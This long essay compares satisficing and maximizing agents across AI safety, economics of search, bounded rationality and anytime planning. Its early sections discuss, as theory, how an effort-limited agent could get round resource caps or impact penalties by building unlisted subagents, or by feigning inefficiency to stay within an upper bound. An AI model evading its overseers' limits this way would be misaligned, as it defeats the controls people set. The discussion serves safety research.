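Readers of Armstrong's 2011 post objected that he had conflated two kinds of agent. One is satisfied once its *expected* number of paperclips reaches 9. The other maximizes the expected value of a utility that rises with each paperclip up to 9 and then stays flat. The two respond differently to a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The first agent accepts it because the expected number of paperclips is 10. The second values any number of paperclips above 9 at only 9, so the gamble is worth almost nothing to it. It has no reason to become an ordinary paperclip maximizer, which would take such gambles.

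Armstrong replied that agents with the threshold tend to become maximizers, that agents with the flat utility already are maximizers, and that the remaining disagreement was only about words. He seems right about the labels, but he overlooks a practical difference. The agent with the flat utility would want a helper that was also indifferent to a tenth paperclip, and such a helper might be less dangerous.

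The definition of a satisficer matters less once the agent has to save effort, because the preference for the helper comes from what the agent counts as a cost. Another reader preferred to define a satisficer as an agent that values paperclips minus costs, which amounts to a resource price. Suppose the task in the example is worth 1,000. If the agent counts only its own costs, doing the task scores 900 and building the helper scores 990. An agent with a threshold or a flat utility also builds the helper if it minimizes its own effort.

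### Adding an upper limit

Maximizing never conflicts with a minimum, since doing better can't take an agent below it. In *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong looked at agents for which doing better can be wrong. One is his "doubly bounded satisficer", which tries to keep its expected utility between a lower limit q and an upper limit r. It generally won't turn itself into a maximizer of that utility, because it might then overshoot r.

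He illustrated this with a choice between two numbers drawn at random from 0 to 1. An agent that always takes the larger number gets 2/3 on average, and one that picks blindly gets 1/2. A narrow permitted range for the average around 1/2 allows blind picking and rules out maximizing, but a range around 2/3 allows maximizing. The protection therefore depends on where the designer sets the range.

The limits also apply only to expected utility, which is an average. Armstrong conceded in the comments that the agent could adopt a maximizing policy and mix in some deliberate inefficiency, so the design "isn't really any better" than a satisficer. Suppose the range is 0.4 to 0.6, and a helper would certainly achieve a utility of 1. The agent can build the helper and toss a coin to decide whether to switch it on. If the utility is 0 when the helper stays off, the expected utility is 0.5, which is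 within the range. A doubly bounded satisficer with no interest in saving effort might or might not do this. But if building the helper and tossing the coin takes 10 units of effort, and doing a mediocre job on its own takes 100, a satisficer that minimizes effort will choose the helper and the coin.

The upper limit doesn't make the agent reflectively stable, either. Armstrong called the design highly unstable and expected it to turn itself into something else very quickly. Readers in 2011 had suggested limiting the outcome instead, by penalizing any paperclips beyond the ninth. He answered that such an agent would be a maximizer and would have the same reason as Bostrom's agent to keep checking its count.

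### Counting what the helper spends

Given these numbers, the remedy seems to be to count the helpers' work as part of the agent's own. *History Matters* (Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method for groups of AI agents that does this. Passing a task on takes an agent less effort than doing it, but the training objective adds up the effort of every agent in the group, so handing a 100-unit task to a colleague who will use 10,000 units makes the score worse. The method relies on a fixed list of agents whose abilities and effort levels are known to everyone in the group. An agent that can build new helpers or hire strangers could get work done by something that isn't on the list.

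To extend the list, the designer has to say what counts as a helper. Armstrong called this the subagent problem, where a subagent is any agent that the original creates or uses to carry out its task. He pointed out in *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015) that an AI told to achieve something within a fixed number of computer cycles can create a subagent with the same goal and no such limit. Limits on energy fail in the same way. He doubted that anyone could define a subagent well enough to forbid this. A corporation, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code that occasionally communicate might be one, and a pile of rocks with water running through it might be a work of art or a slow computer.

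Armstrong's best attempt at a definition was to look for things that react intelligently and plan, and so would stop a random event such as a meteor strike from having much effect on the future. But an AI could build subagents that didn't react in whatever way the definition specified. The following year, in *Tackling the subagent problem*, he tried measuring how much information a subagent processes. In his example, a robot has to find a paperclip behind one of a hundred doors while its maker sleeps. It succeeds 1% of the time if it opens a door at random, and every time if it listens to an announcement of the right door. The difference shows that it is processing information on its maker's behalf. Armstrong thought this approach would probably fail too "without something more".

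Tyler had been more hopeful. He proposed that a machine should treat the minions it builds as part of its own body and switch them off when it switches off. It should also keep track of its subcontractors and tell them to stop. He admitted that some risk would remain but expected such steps to be "pretty effective". His proposal suits a machine that recognizes its helpers as helpers, but Armstrong was worried about a machine that has a reason not to recognize them.

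A designer could try to avoid the definition by counting all the energy that anyone uses beyond what they would have used if the agent had never been switched on. This total would include the helper's 10,000 units, whatever the helper was made of, but also the energy a patient uses in the thirty years he lives after the agent cures him. An agent told to minimize the total could lower it by cutting off a city's electricity. A resource cap is safer here, although the agent might still cut off the city to make room for a plan that would otherwise exceed it.

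The agent's resource use has to be compared with that of a world without the agent. If the agent instead compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on, it is penalized only for creating the helper, because the helper would keep working even if the agent sat idle. Armstrong found a similar problem with penalties on an AI's impact on the world, and his *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) collects ways in which subagents can undermine them. He noted that one such penalty is zero once the subagent exists, and wrote that he felt the general problem of identifying subagents was unsolvable.

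### Delegation in existing systems

Armstrong, Yudkowsky and Soares argue from definitions and thought experiments. *Mild optimization* says it would be difficult to use current machine learning systems to demonstrate an AI building a second AI that optimizes harder. But software agents now routinely hand work to other models, so some steps of the argument can be compared with how these agents behave.

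The closest experimental match is *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026), which paired an expensive, highly capable language model with a small, cheap one and told the expensive model that the cheapest plan was the one in which it took the fewest steps itself. On 694 search questions, the expensive model's calls fell from 8.2 per question to 4.2, while the small model made 194. The expensive model answered 663 questions correctly both with and without help, and its bill fell to 41% of the original amount.

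As in the example of the helper, the agent did less and the total number of steps rose enormously. The small model's steps were so cheap, though, that counting them didn't reverse the result. On coding tasks, where Gu and Lin also priced the work of the larger of their two small models, the total came to between 38% and 57% of the original cost. They couldn't do the same for the search questions because their records didn't include how much text the small model had processed in each call. The experiment provides little evidence about what an agent would choose for itself, since the model was instructed to delegate.

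Some models delegate without being told to. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the prompts neither required nor forbade helpers. Claude Sonnet 5 used them in 61 of 100 runs, and Claude Opus 5 in none. Sonnet 5 and Fable generally covered more of the material in runs with helpers, which doesn't look like an attempt to do less work. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 started helpers in 89% of its attempts at accounting tasks, an average of 4.9 per task. The paper attributed heavy delegation to the models' preferences because it wasn't associated with better results. Neither finding shows that a model delegated to save itself effort.

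Training can also leave most of the helpers' work out of the count. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model trained to direct several helpers at once. Its resource use was measured in "critical steps", which add the model's own steps to those of the longest-running helper at each stage. If the model takes one step to start ten helpers and each works for 20 steps, the count is 21, although the system has taken 201 steps. An eleventh helper working for 20 steps would not raise the count. The developers chose this measure because they wanted fast answers, and it is accurate for that purpose.

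Even so, the model tended to settle into doing everything alone during training, so the developers added a temporary reward for starting helpers. This reward risked making the model start many helpers without dividing the work usefully, so they added another temporary reward for subtasks that the helpers finished.

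## The shopper who pays for every look

Most of the agents so far could inspect their plans without using resources. If inspection uses resources too, a frugal agent has to count them. Economists have argued since the 1960s that counting the resources used in search removes the difference between a satisficer and a maximizer. In *The Economics of Information* (1961), George Stigler gave the example of a used-car buyer, who should visit sellers until one more visit costs as much as it can be expected to save. John McCall applied similar reasoning to job seekers in *Economics of Information and Job Search* (1970). In this view, a person who takes the first option above some threshold is a maximizer who has taken into account the resources used in searching.

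### A threshold that comes from a maximization

Suppose a shopper sees offers one at a time, and each look costs him c. An offer can be worth anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and he can always go back to an earlier one. If the best offer so far is worth v, the next look beats it with probability 1 − v, and when it does, the improvement averages half of 1 − v. The expected gain from one more look is therefore

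(1 − v)²/2.

He should look again if this is more than c and stop if it is less. The two are equal at

r = 1 − √(2c),

which economists call the reservation value. If a look costs 0.02, r is 0.8. One offer in five is above 0.8, so the search takes five looks on average. The offer he accepts is worth 0.9 on average, the looks cost him 0.1, and he keeps 0.8. The amount he keeps always equals r, because r is the offer that would make him indifferent between accepting and searching on.

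The shopper only has to think one look ahead. His best offer never gets worse, so if another look isn't worth its cost now, no later look will be. For the same reason, his threshold stays the same however many offers are left.

This shopper is an optimizer, although he looks like Simon's satisficer because he accepts the first offer above a fixed level and ignores the rest. He uses the level that maximizes the value of the accepted offer minus the cost of all his looks. This is the earlier formula for a resource price, u(x) − λn(x), with looks as the resource. Pricing resources removed the threshold from the agent's instructions in the example of the five plans, but here the best way to follow such instructions is to use a threshold.

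The threshold also beats choosing the number of looks in advance, as Stigler's buyer did. A shopper who searched that way and took the best offer would do best with six looks. The best of six offers averages 0.857, so after paying 0.12 for the looks he would keep about 0.737 on average. With the threshold he keeps an average of 0.8, because he can stop as soon as he sees a good enough offer and keep looking until he does.

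### When looking gets cheaper

If the cost of a look falls from 0.02 to 0.005, the threshold rises to 0.9 and the search takes ten looks on average. At a cost of 0.00005, the threshold is 0.99 and the average search takes a hundred looks. If looking were free, the threshold would be 1 and the shopper would never settle for less than the best possible offer, so he accepted offers as low as 0.8 only because of the cost of looking.

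A threshold that someone had simply set at 0.8 wouldn't change with the price of a look. If each look cost 0.005, a shopper using that threshold would still stop after about five looks and would have 0.875 left after paying for them, compared with 0.9 for the maximizer. He would lose 0.025 by not responding to the lower price, and he would search half as much as the maximizer.

Cheaper looks do reduce the maximizer's total search cost here, from 0.1 to 0.05, because no offer can be worth more than 1. For other kinds of offers, r is the value at which the average amount by which an offer exceeds r equals c, with offers below r counted as zero. The table compares the evenly spread offers with two kinds that have no upper limit. In the first, the chance that an offer exceeds z falls exponentially, as e⁻ᶻ. In the second, it falls much more slowly, as 1/z² for z above 1, so very large offers are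 rare but not negligible.

| Offers | Cost per look | Threshold | Average looks | Average search bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.10 |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Exponential | 0.02 | 3.9 | 50 | 1 |
| Exponential | 0.005 | 5.3 | 200 | 1 |
| Occasional enormous offers | 0.02 | 50 | 2,500 | 50 |
| Occasional enormous offers | 0.005 | 200 | 40,000 | 200 |

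With exponential offers, cutting the price of a look to a quarter makes the shopper take four times as many looks, so his bill stays the same. With occasional enormous offers, the same cut makes him take sixteen times as many, and his bill quadruples. A price per look therefore doesn't guarantee a small bill. To guarantee that, a designer would have to cap the number of looks. A cap of 50 would limit the bill to 1 in every row.

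A fixed threshold can also be demanding if it is high enough. In *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018) studied an agent that repeatedly chooses among options whose chances of reward are unknown, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Their algorithm subtracts the threshold from each option's average reward, multiplies the result by the number of times the agent has tried that option, and picks the option with the highest score. While every option falls short of the threshold, this favours the least-tried options. Once some options pass it, the algorithm favours those the agent has tried more often.

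If three machines pay out with probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, an agent with a threshold of 0.5 can settle on either of the last two. A threshold of 0.7 leaves only the best machine, so a satisficer has to find the optimum. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi set the threshold halfway between the best option and the second best and showed, using some approximations, that the agent's total expected loss then stays below a finite limit. But setting the threshold there requires already knowing roughly how good the two best options are, which is much of what the search was meant to find out. Without that knowledge, the loss keeps growing with the number of trials.

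### An experiment with sums of money

It is hard to tell from people's final choices whether they search this way, because any choice fits a satisficer who saw that option first and had a low enough threshold. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, therefore recorded how people's selections changed during the search.

Students at New York University chose from lists of 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money, each written out in words as a string of three or seven additions and subtractions. They knew how the values were distributed, with an average of about $4 and a maximum of $35. In an ordinary version of the task, with no time limit, 22 students made 657 choices. They missed the best amount almost 38% of the time and gave up an average of $3.12 per round.

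In the main version, 76 students had up to two minutes per list and could change their selection whenever they liked. The computer recorded each student's selection at a random moment in each round, which the student learned only after the round ended. Since any recorded selection might determine their pay, students had reason to keep the best sum they had found so far selected at all times.

Most students seem to have worked out one sum at a time and switched when they found a better one. For almost 70% of the students, more than nine switches in ten were to a larger sum. Caplin and colleagues considered whether students had looked at every sum and miscalculated. Errors large enough to explain the final choices would have caused many more switches to worse sums than the students made. Even with such errors, the model predicted that students would miss the best sum 44% of the time in the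 longest, hardest lists, but they missed it 81% of the time.

For the 68 students whose switches best fitted this kind of search, the experimenters then estimated the level that best separated the amounts at which the students stopped from those at which they kept looking.

| Stopping level | List of 10 sums | List of 20 sums | List of 40 sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three operations per sum | $9.54 | $11.18 | $15.54 |
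| Seven operations per sum | $6.36 | $9.95 | $10.84 |

These levels correctly classified about 86% of the decisions to stop or continue when the sums were simple and about 78% when they were complicated. Stopping at random would have matched 50%. A self-imposed time limit would not explain the pattern, because students who found a large amount right away stopped quickly and those who switched most often took longest.

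The level fell when the sums were harder, as the shopper's formula predicts, because each look took more effort. It also rose with the length of the list, though under the formula length should make no difference. In the ordinary version of the task, the level for simple sums went from $10.05 in lists of ten to $16.38 in lists of forty. If students valued money in proportion to its amount, both levels could be optimal only if they would have paid about 32 cents to avoid working out a simple sum in the short list and 6 cents in the long one. Nothing about the sums would explain such a difference. Caplin and colleagues suggest that students may search too much in long lists, or may bring in a habit from everyday life, where looking through a large selection helps people learn what is available.

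In the main version of the task, the computer had probably already recorded a student's selection by late in a round, so further effort was less likely to help. An optimal searcher would therefore have lowered the level he would accept as time passed. Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that the students did this either, and thought the students might be using a rule of thumb that works reasonably well in many settings, as Simon had proposed.

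None of this shows how a student arrived at a level. The experimenters didn't measure how unpleasant the arithmetic was, and in the shopper's problem any threshold r between 0 and 1 is optimal if the cost c is (1 − r)²/2. A student who stopped at a given level may have calculated it, learned it from experience or guessed. The estimates also assume that everyone facing the same kind of list had the same level, apart from random variation, so they provide little information about any one student. The effect of list length is evidence against exact optimization. It fits Simon's idea that people aim higher when good options are plentiful, but we can't use that idea to predict how much higher.

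Other experiments have suggested rules between the two theories. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, tracked people's eye movements and found a stopping rule that combined features of optimal search and satisficing. Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Information Acquisition*, tested a rule under which people act as if their next round of searching were their last. In the shopper's problem, this short-sighted rule gives exactly the optimal threshold, so a person could stop at the right level without solving the whole problem, at least when the search is this simple.

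### How long to spend choosing the threshold

The shopper could calculate r because he knew the range of offers, the odds and the cost of a look. A real shopper would have to find these out, and could use the same time to look at more offers. With a threshold of s, he keeps on average

(1 + s)/2 − c/(1 − s).

If a look costs 0.02, a threshold of 0.8 leaves him with 0.8, and a threshold of 0.7 leaves him with about 0.783. The difference is less than the cost of a single look, so if he has guessed 0.7, improving the guess isn't worth even the effort of one look. If he has guessed 0.95, he is left with only 0.575, and more thought would be well worth it. But he can't tell which situation he is in without doing some of the calculation he hoped to avoid.

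This is the start of a regress. Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, calls the original decision P and writes F(P) for the same decision with the cost of thinking about it included. To set up F(P), he imagines someone who starts with a free rule of thumb and can move closer to the perfect decision through costly effort. If T is the amount of effort, C its cost per unit and Π the payoff from the resulting decision X(T), the problem is to choose T so as to

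maximize E[Π(X(T))] − CT.

Solving F(P) also takes effort, and including that effort gives a third problem, F²(P), and so on without end. In 1964, the economists William Baumol and Richard Quandt called the solution to F(P) an "optimally imperfect decision". Conlisk asked why someone who couldn't find the best answer to P should be able to find the best answer to F(P), which is often more complicated. The economist Miles Kimball writes in *Cognitive Economics* that deciding how long to spend on a decision is almost always strictly harder than the decision itself. The shopper's one-line formula is easy only because someone has already given him the odds.

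Conlisk recommended that economists study P and F(P) and, at least at first, ignore the rest. He thought F²(P) was already too convoluted to describe anything people do. This is a sensible way to build a model, but it doesn't settle why an agent would be justified in stopping at F(P).

### Whether to call this bounded rationality

The economists claimed that satisficing is optimizing with search costs. Simon pointed out in his Nobel lecture that he had proved the same formal equivalence in 1956, using the sale of a house as his example. He complained that Stigler had poured search theory "back into the old bottle of classical utility maximization". He still objected that a real seller seldom knows the costs and returns he would have to compare, whereas an aspiration level lets him decide without them.

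Gigerenzer and Todd, psychologists who followed Simon, sharpened the objection in their 1999 chapter *Fast and Frugal Heuristics*. Their example is Charles Darwin, who at 29 used a scrap of paper to list the advantages and disadvantages of marrying. Suppose he has considered two consequences, children and a constant companion, and wants to know whether to consider a third. To stop at the optimal point, he must imagine what the third might be, estimate its probability and value, and work out how likely it is to change his mind. He must also estimate what else he could do with the time, such as dissecting another barnacle, and then account for the time and effort that all these estimates take. Gigerenzer and Todd conclude that Darwin could decide faster if he had unlimited powers of reason and simply considered everything.

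They therefore reject the common use of "bounded rationality" to mean optimization under constraints. In their view, a theory that limits the search but requires the agent to calculate that limit perfectly still assumes unbounded rationality. Their example of a bounded method sorts heart attack patients by risk with at most three yes-or-no questions. If a patient's systolic blood pressure is below 91, the doctor classes him as high risk at once. If it isn't, and he is under 62.5 years old, he is low risk. If he is older, she checks whether his heart is beating abnormally fast. One hospital measured as many as 19 indicators for such patients, but the three questions were more accurate than some complex statistical methods that used far more information.

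The doctor never has to work out whether a fourth question would be worth asking. The designers who chose the three questions and the cut-offs may have optimized them, but they could do this once, without a patient waiting, and doctors can reuse the result. Engineers have a similar choice when they decide how long a program should compute before it acts. The argument against optimization under constraints is strongest when each person has to optimize afresh, as Darwin would, and weaker against a fixed rule that someone else has worked out in advance.

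### Learning the threshold

The shopper could also learn the threshold from experience instead of calculating it. Suppose he doesn't know the odds and starts with an arbitrary threshold. After each look, he lowers it by a tenth of what the look cost. Whenever an offer exceeds the threshold, he also raises it by a tenth of the excess. If each look costs 0.02, a threshold of 0.8 falls by 0.002 per look and rises by an average of 0.01 on one look in five, or 0.002 per look, so the changes cancel out on average. A threshold of 0.9 falls just as fast but rises by an average of only 0.0005 per look, so it drifts down. Over many shopping trips, the threshold tends to settle near r.

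Simon wrote that, in the long run, aspiration levels that adapt to experience might lead to the same choices as optimization with search costs included. Conlisk likewise saw learning or adaptation as the apparent way out of the regress, but he called the conditions for reaching the optimum "delicate". The person has to face a long series of problems, the right amount of effort has to be the same in each, and the adjustments have to converge. The shopper meets the first two conditions if he keeps buying similar things at similar prices, but Darwin, deciding whether to marry, doesn't. Even the shopper has to settle on adjusting by a tenth rather than a half or a hundredth, and trying to find the best fraction first would restart the regress.

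### Can the regress end?

In the most ambitious defence of optimization, Lipman (1991) accepts the whole regress and looks for a point where it closes. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* describes someone who can take $100 or an unknown prize, which is nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. She has all the information she needs but doesn't know what it implies, so her real options include trying to work out the answer, using a computer, or buying a book of methods. She may also be uncertain about these, which gives her further options for reducing that uncertainty.

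Lipman asked whether a set of options can include every way for the shopper to resolve her uncertainty about the options in that set. He proved that such a set exists, although building it may require continuing beyond all the finite steps. He argued that once a model includes everything she could do and how she perceives it, she must choose whatever seems best to her. It is then consistent to describe a person of limited rationality as using the "optimal" procedure.

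The proof resolves the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't help the shopper choose his threshold. Lipman said explicitly that the economist considers the infinite sequence when building the model and that the agent doesn't think it through. The choice is also optimal only according to the agent's own perceptions, which may be badly mistaken. A shopper who wrongly believes that 0.95 is a sensible threshold counts as optimal in this sense, even though he loses more than a quarter of what he could have kept. In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, Mongin used the regress to question whether optimizing is enough to make an agent rational.

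In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) answers by giving up the search for a single final problem. He considers a traveller who wants a hotel room for less than $150, within five miles of a conference, with at least three stars and breakfast. She rejects an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away and books one that barely meets her criteria and costs nearly $150. Simon's followers would call the booking rational because she decided in a sensible way. The philosopher Michael Slote would call it right because it is good enough. Thorstad thinks they would both be excusing a choice she would probably reverse if someone pointed out the $100 room.

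He proposes to judge each level separately, by a maximizing standard. The booking is irrational because a better room was available. Her use of satisficing can still be rational if no other way of deciding would have done better, counting the effort of deciding. The same approach applies to the regress. How to act, how to decide and how to choose a way of deciding are separate questions, and nobody has to answer them all at once. Thorstad suggests that people may face only the first few levels, since they can't respond to reasons at the higher ones. When they choose a way of deciding, they may rely largely on feelings, such as a sense of being wrong, rather than further calculation.

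Thorstad argues that satisficing doesn't end the regress on its own, because someone could deliberate about where to set the threshold, in what order to look and when to adjust. The theorist Jon Elster had proposed that, at some level, a person should stop deliberating and take a satisfactory action. Thorstad agrees that people should act without further deliberation at some point, but objects that doing so doesn't guarantee a satisfactory result.

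Thorstad's position preserves much of what the economists wanted without making the traveller do their calculations. A critic can compare her booking with the best room in town, but she doesn't have to search the town to satisfy the critic. Thorstad's position also limits when the burden of searching can excuse stopping early. He discusses Slote's example of a woman who sells her house for a satisfactory price when she could get more with no extra delay or risk. Thorstad thinks the seller has no good reason to refuse the money, which she could at least give to charity. Like a shopper whose next look is free and sure to succeed, she can't defend stopping at good enough by pointing to the burden of going on.

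## The planner that must decide when to stop thinking

Engineers face the shopper's problem when they build a machine that has to plan while time is passing, except that the machine uses up time on a single decision instead of paying for new offers. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) describes a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, and someone behind it puts objects down at irregular intervals. The robot has to identify each object after it comes into view and before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to be right, but a correct answer is useless once the object has gone.

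### An answer that is always ready

A conventional program gives no answer until it finishes. If it needs three seconds to identify an object and the robot has only two, the robot has nothing to act on. Dean and Boddy proposed programs that always have an answer ready and improve it as they run, which they named "anytime algorithms". The robot can stop such a program at any time, or pause it and resume later with almost no overhead. In *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, Zilberstein (1996) recommended them for jobs such as diagnosing faults and controlling mobile robots, where computing the best answer is impossible or not worth the expense.

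A performance profile is a curve showing how good an answer to expect after each amount of computing time. Suppose the profile is

q(t) = 1 − e⁻ᵗ,

so that quality starts at 0 and approaches 1 without reaching it. If each unit of time costs c, an answer delivered at time t has a net value of

1 − e⁻ᵗ − ct.

At time t, quality is rising at a rate of e⁻ᵗ. Further thought pays for itself as long as that rate is above c, so the best time to stop is

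t = ln(1/c).

If the time penalty subtracts 0.1 per unit of time, the planner should stop at t = 2.3, with a quality of 0.90 and a net value of 0.67 after the total penalty of 0.23. If the penalty is 0.01 per unit, it should stop at t = 4.6, with a quality of 0.99 and a net value of 0.94. Reducing the penalty to a tenth therefore doubles the thinking time. If the penalty is 1 or more per unit, the planner should act at once on whatever answer it starts with.

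The robot often has several objects to identify at once. For profiles with diminishing returns, like this one, Dean and Boddy's method gives each small slice of time to the object whose answer it would improve most. Suppose two objects share 3 units of time, and a good answer about the first is worth twice as much as one about the second. The robot should spend about 1.85 units on the first and 1.15 on the second, because another moment would then add the same value to either. Dean and Boddy didn't count the time spent on this scheduling, arguing that the method is simple enough for that time to be negligible when there are few objects.

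### When another step is worth taking

Most planners don't have a smooth curve to consult. They have several possible actions, an estimate of how good each one is, and a choice of computations that might change those estimates. A computation is useful only if it might lead the agent to take a different action. Let mᵢ be the current estimate for action i and mᵢ′ the estimate after one more computation, which costs c. The value of doing that computation and then acting is

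E[max mᵢ′] − max mᵢ − c,

where E stands for the average over the results the computation might have.

This formula assumes that the agent will act straight after the computation. The true value of a computation also includes the value of any later computations it makes worthwhile, but calculating that requires planning all the agent's future thinking. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used the simpler formula and called the shortcut the "single-step assumption". They tested a program that chose its computations by their estimated value at the board game Othello. Its opponent used alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips only those lines of play that can't affect the choice of move. Both programs judged positions in the same way, but theirs won soundly and examined significantly fewer positions.

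Russell and Wefald also showed that the assumption doesn't hold in general. For example, an agent might have to choose between a familiar route that succeeds 70% of the time and a new one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. It can simulate the new route as often as it likes, with a penalty of c for each simulation. Its estimate for the new route starts at 50%. One successful simulation would raise that to 67%, which is still below 70%, and a failure would lower it. No single simulation can change the agent's choice, so under the one-step rule it takes the familiar route without simulating anything, even if c is close to zero.

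Two successes in a row would raise the estimate to 75%, improving the agent's prospects by five percentage points. The chance of this is one in three, so the average gain is about 0.017. The agent runs the second simulation only if the first succeeds, so it runs one and a half on average. Trying for two successes is therefore worthwhile whenever each simulation reduces the agent's utility by less than about 0.011.

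An agent that follows the one-step rule may stop thinking too early, but it never thinks for longer than it should. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) proved this in *Selecting Computations*, the source of the example's model, by showing that whenever the rule recommends a computation, the optimal policy also continues computing. An observer who measured only computing time would therefore miss the agent's mistake and consider it efficient.

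Hay and colleagues also asked how much an optimal agent might think. With the two routes, the number of simulations is at most

0.7 × 0.3/c − 3,

which comes to 207 if each one costs 0.001. But some problems have no such limit. Suppose the familiar route succeeds half the time and the new one succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. Knowing which would be worth 1/12 on average, so at a cost of 0.001 the optimal agent runs at most 83 simulations on average. In any particular case, though, it may run far more. Whenever its successes and failures are level, it is exactly as uncertain as it was at the start, and if simulating was worthwhile then, it is worthwhile now. Hay and colleagues used this case to refute the natural idea that an optimal agent never spends more on deciding than the decision is worth. A very long run of level results is unlikely, but a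 designer who wants to rule it out has to add a budget or a deadline.

### Watching the answer improve

The simplest way to use a performance profile is to fix the stopping time before the planner starts. This works if every problem follows the profile closely. If some problems are easier or harder than average, it is better to check progress during the run and revise the stopping time. Eric Hansen and Shlomo Zilberstein designed two monitors that do this in 2001. One stops the planner when the next step no longer seems worth the time it takes. The other uses the profile to calculate a policy beforehand that takes the rest of the run into account.

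Both monitors need a profile. According to *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* (Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, 2018), building one often requires solving more than a thousand sample problems to completion, which can take days or weeks if the problems are complex. The work has to be repeated if the program changes. The profile is also an average, so it may fit the next problem badly. Svegliato and colleagues instead fitted a curve to the planner's progress on the current problem and extrapolated it.

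They compared the methods on the travelling salesman problem, in which a planner looks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, here 50 to 90. The program starts with a tour and improves it by swapping parts of it. Each monitor checked about every tenth of a second. The table shows the range of average losses in net value across the five problem sizes.

| Source of the forecast | Monitor looks one step ahead | Monitor looks at the rest of the run |
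|---|---|---|
| Profile compiled in advance | 34–57% | 1.8–3.7% |
| Curve fitted during the run | 14–37% | 1.1–1.6% |

How far ahead the monitor looked mattered much more than where its forecast came from. These programs often run for a while with hardly any improvement in the answer, and a monitor that looks only one step ahead mistakes this for the end of progress.

The one-step monitor did much better when Svegliato and colleagues used it with a robot's route planner, which has steadily diminishing returns. In a simulated office full of boxes, it scored 85.6 with the fitted curve, against 88.4 for the monitor that looked further ahead. They measured a route's quality by its risk of hitting an obstacle. A real robot drove dangerously between the boxes when they penalized time heavily, and avoided the boxes altogether when they penalized it lightly.

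The controller did what its designers asked in both cases. By penalizing thinking time, though, they had also decided how much extra collision risk to accept for each second saved. Like the resource minimizer that dropped its spare parts, the robot saved resources by giving up a safety margin. A designer who considered some level of risk unacceptable would have to set that level as a threshold, because any route becomes good enough if the time penalty is high enough.

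### Threshold, deadline or optimum

With the quality profile 1 − e⁻ᵗ and a penalty of 0.1 per unit of time, a designer could tell the planner to stop when quality reaches 0.9, to stop at time 2.3, or to calculate the best time to stop. All three instructions lead to the same result here, but their results differ when problems vary in difficulty. Suppose quality after time t is 1 − e⁻ᵏᵗ, where k is larger for easier problems, and the designer has set the threshold and the deadline for problems with k = 1. The table gives the net value of each answer, and its last row gives the average if the four kinds of problem are equally common.

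| Speed k | Stop at quality 0.9 | Stop at time 2.3 | Stop at whichever comes first | Calculated optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.785 | 0.760 | 0.785 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.670 |
| 0.5 | 0.439 | 0.454 | 0.454 | 0.478 |
| 0.1 | −1.403 | −0.025 | −0.025 | 0 |
| Average | 0.123 | 0.465 | 0.471 | 0.487 |

The threshold works well until the planner gets a very hard problem, on which it takes 23 units of time to reach a quality of 0.9. If quality levelled off at 0.85 on some problem, the planner would never stop. The deadline wastes a little time on easy problems but limits the loss on hard ones. A planner that uses both is the capped satisficer from the five-plan example, with time as the resource. It gets within about 3% of the optimum without calculating anything during the run.

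These controllers need different information. The planner needs only a clock to apply a deadline, but to apply a threshold it has to measure the quality of its current answer, which is often impossible to do exactly. The length of the shortest tour is unknown during the search, so Svegliato and colleagues compared each tour with a lower bound on that length. The calculated optimum requires a measure of quality, the profile, and how much value is lost by waiting. Its result of 0.487 in the table also assumes that the planner knows how hard each problem is before starting, so a real controller that had to find this out along the way would do somewhat worse.

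The designer needs some of the same information to choose a sensible threshold and deadline, but can gather it in advance, and a rough estimate is enough. But like the shopper's preset threshold, these settings don't adjust when the penalty for time changes. If that penalty fell to a tenth of its size, the planner with both limits would still stop at 2.3 on an ordinary problem and finish with 0.877, instead of the 0.944 it could have had.

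A planner that stops at the first answer to meet a quality threshold also minimizes its thinking time, just as Vaniver's ordering made a satisficer minimize effort. The planner doesn't have to sort its answers, because an anytime algorithm produces them in order of the time they take. It would have to search again only if someone asked for the fastest program that reaches the threshold.

### The best program a machine can run

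In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian proposed that designers look for the best program rather than the best action. They started from the usual ideal of a perfect maximizer, which no real machine can meet in a complicated world because working out the best action takes time. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would choose perfect moves, but it would run out of time long before making its first move.

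An agent that optimizes its own thinking runs into the regress that troubled Conlisk. Russell and Subramanian avoided it by fixing the machine first. Let M be a machine, E a set of situations it might face, and V(l, M, E) the average value that program l achieves when it runs on M in those situations, with every delay included. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that solves

maximize V(l, M, E) over all programs l that M can run.

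A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. Some of these play legal chess, and at least one of them has the best expected results under tournament rules, though Russell and Subramanian had not identified it.

A designer can find the best program for simpler tasks. Suppose a machine has several decision procedures, each with a known running time and quality. With a fixed deadline, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If each unit of time carries a fixed penalty, the best program is the procedure with the highest quality minus its total time penalty. Neither program reasons about when to stop, because the designer has already done so.

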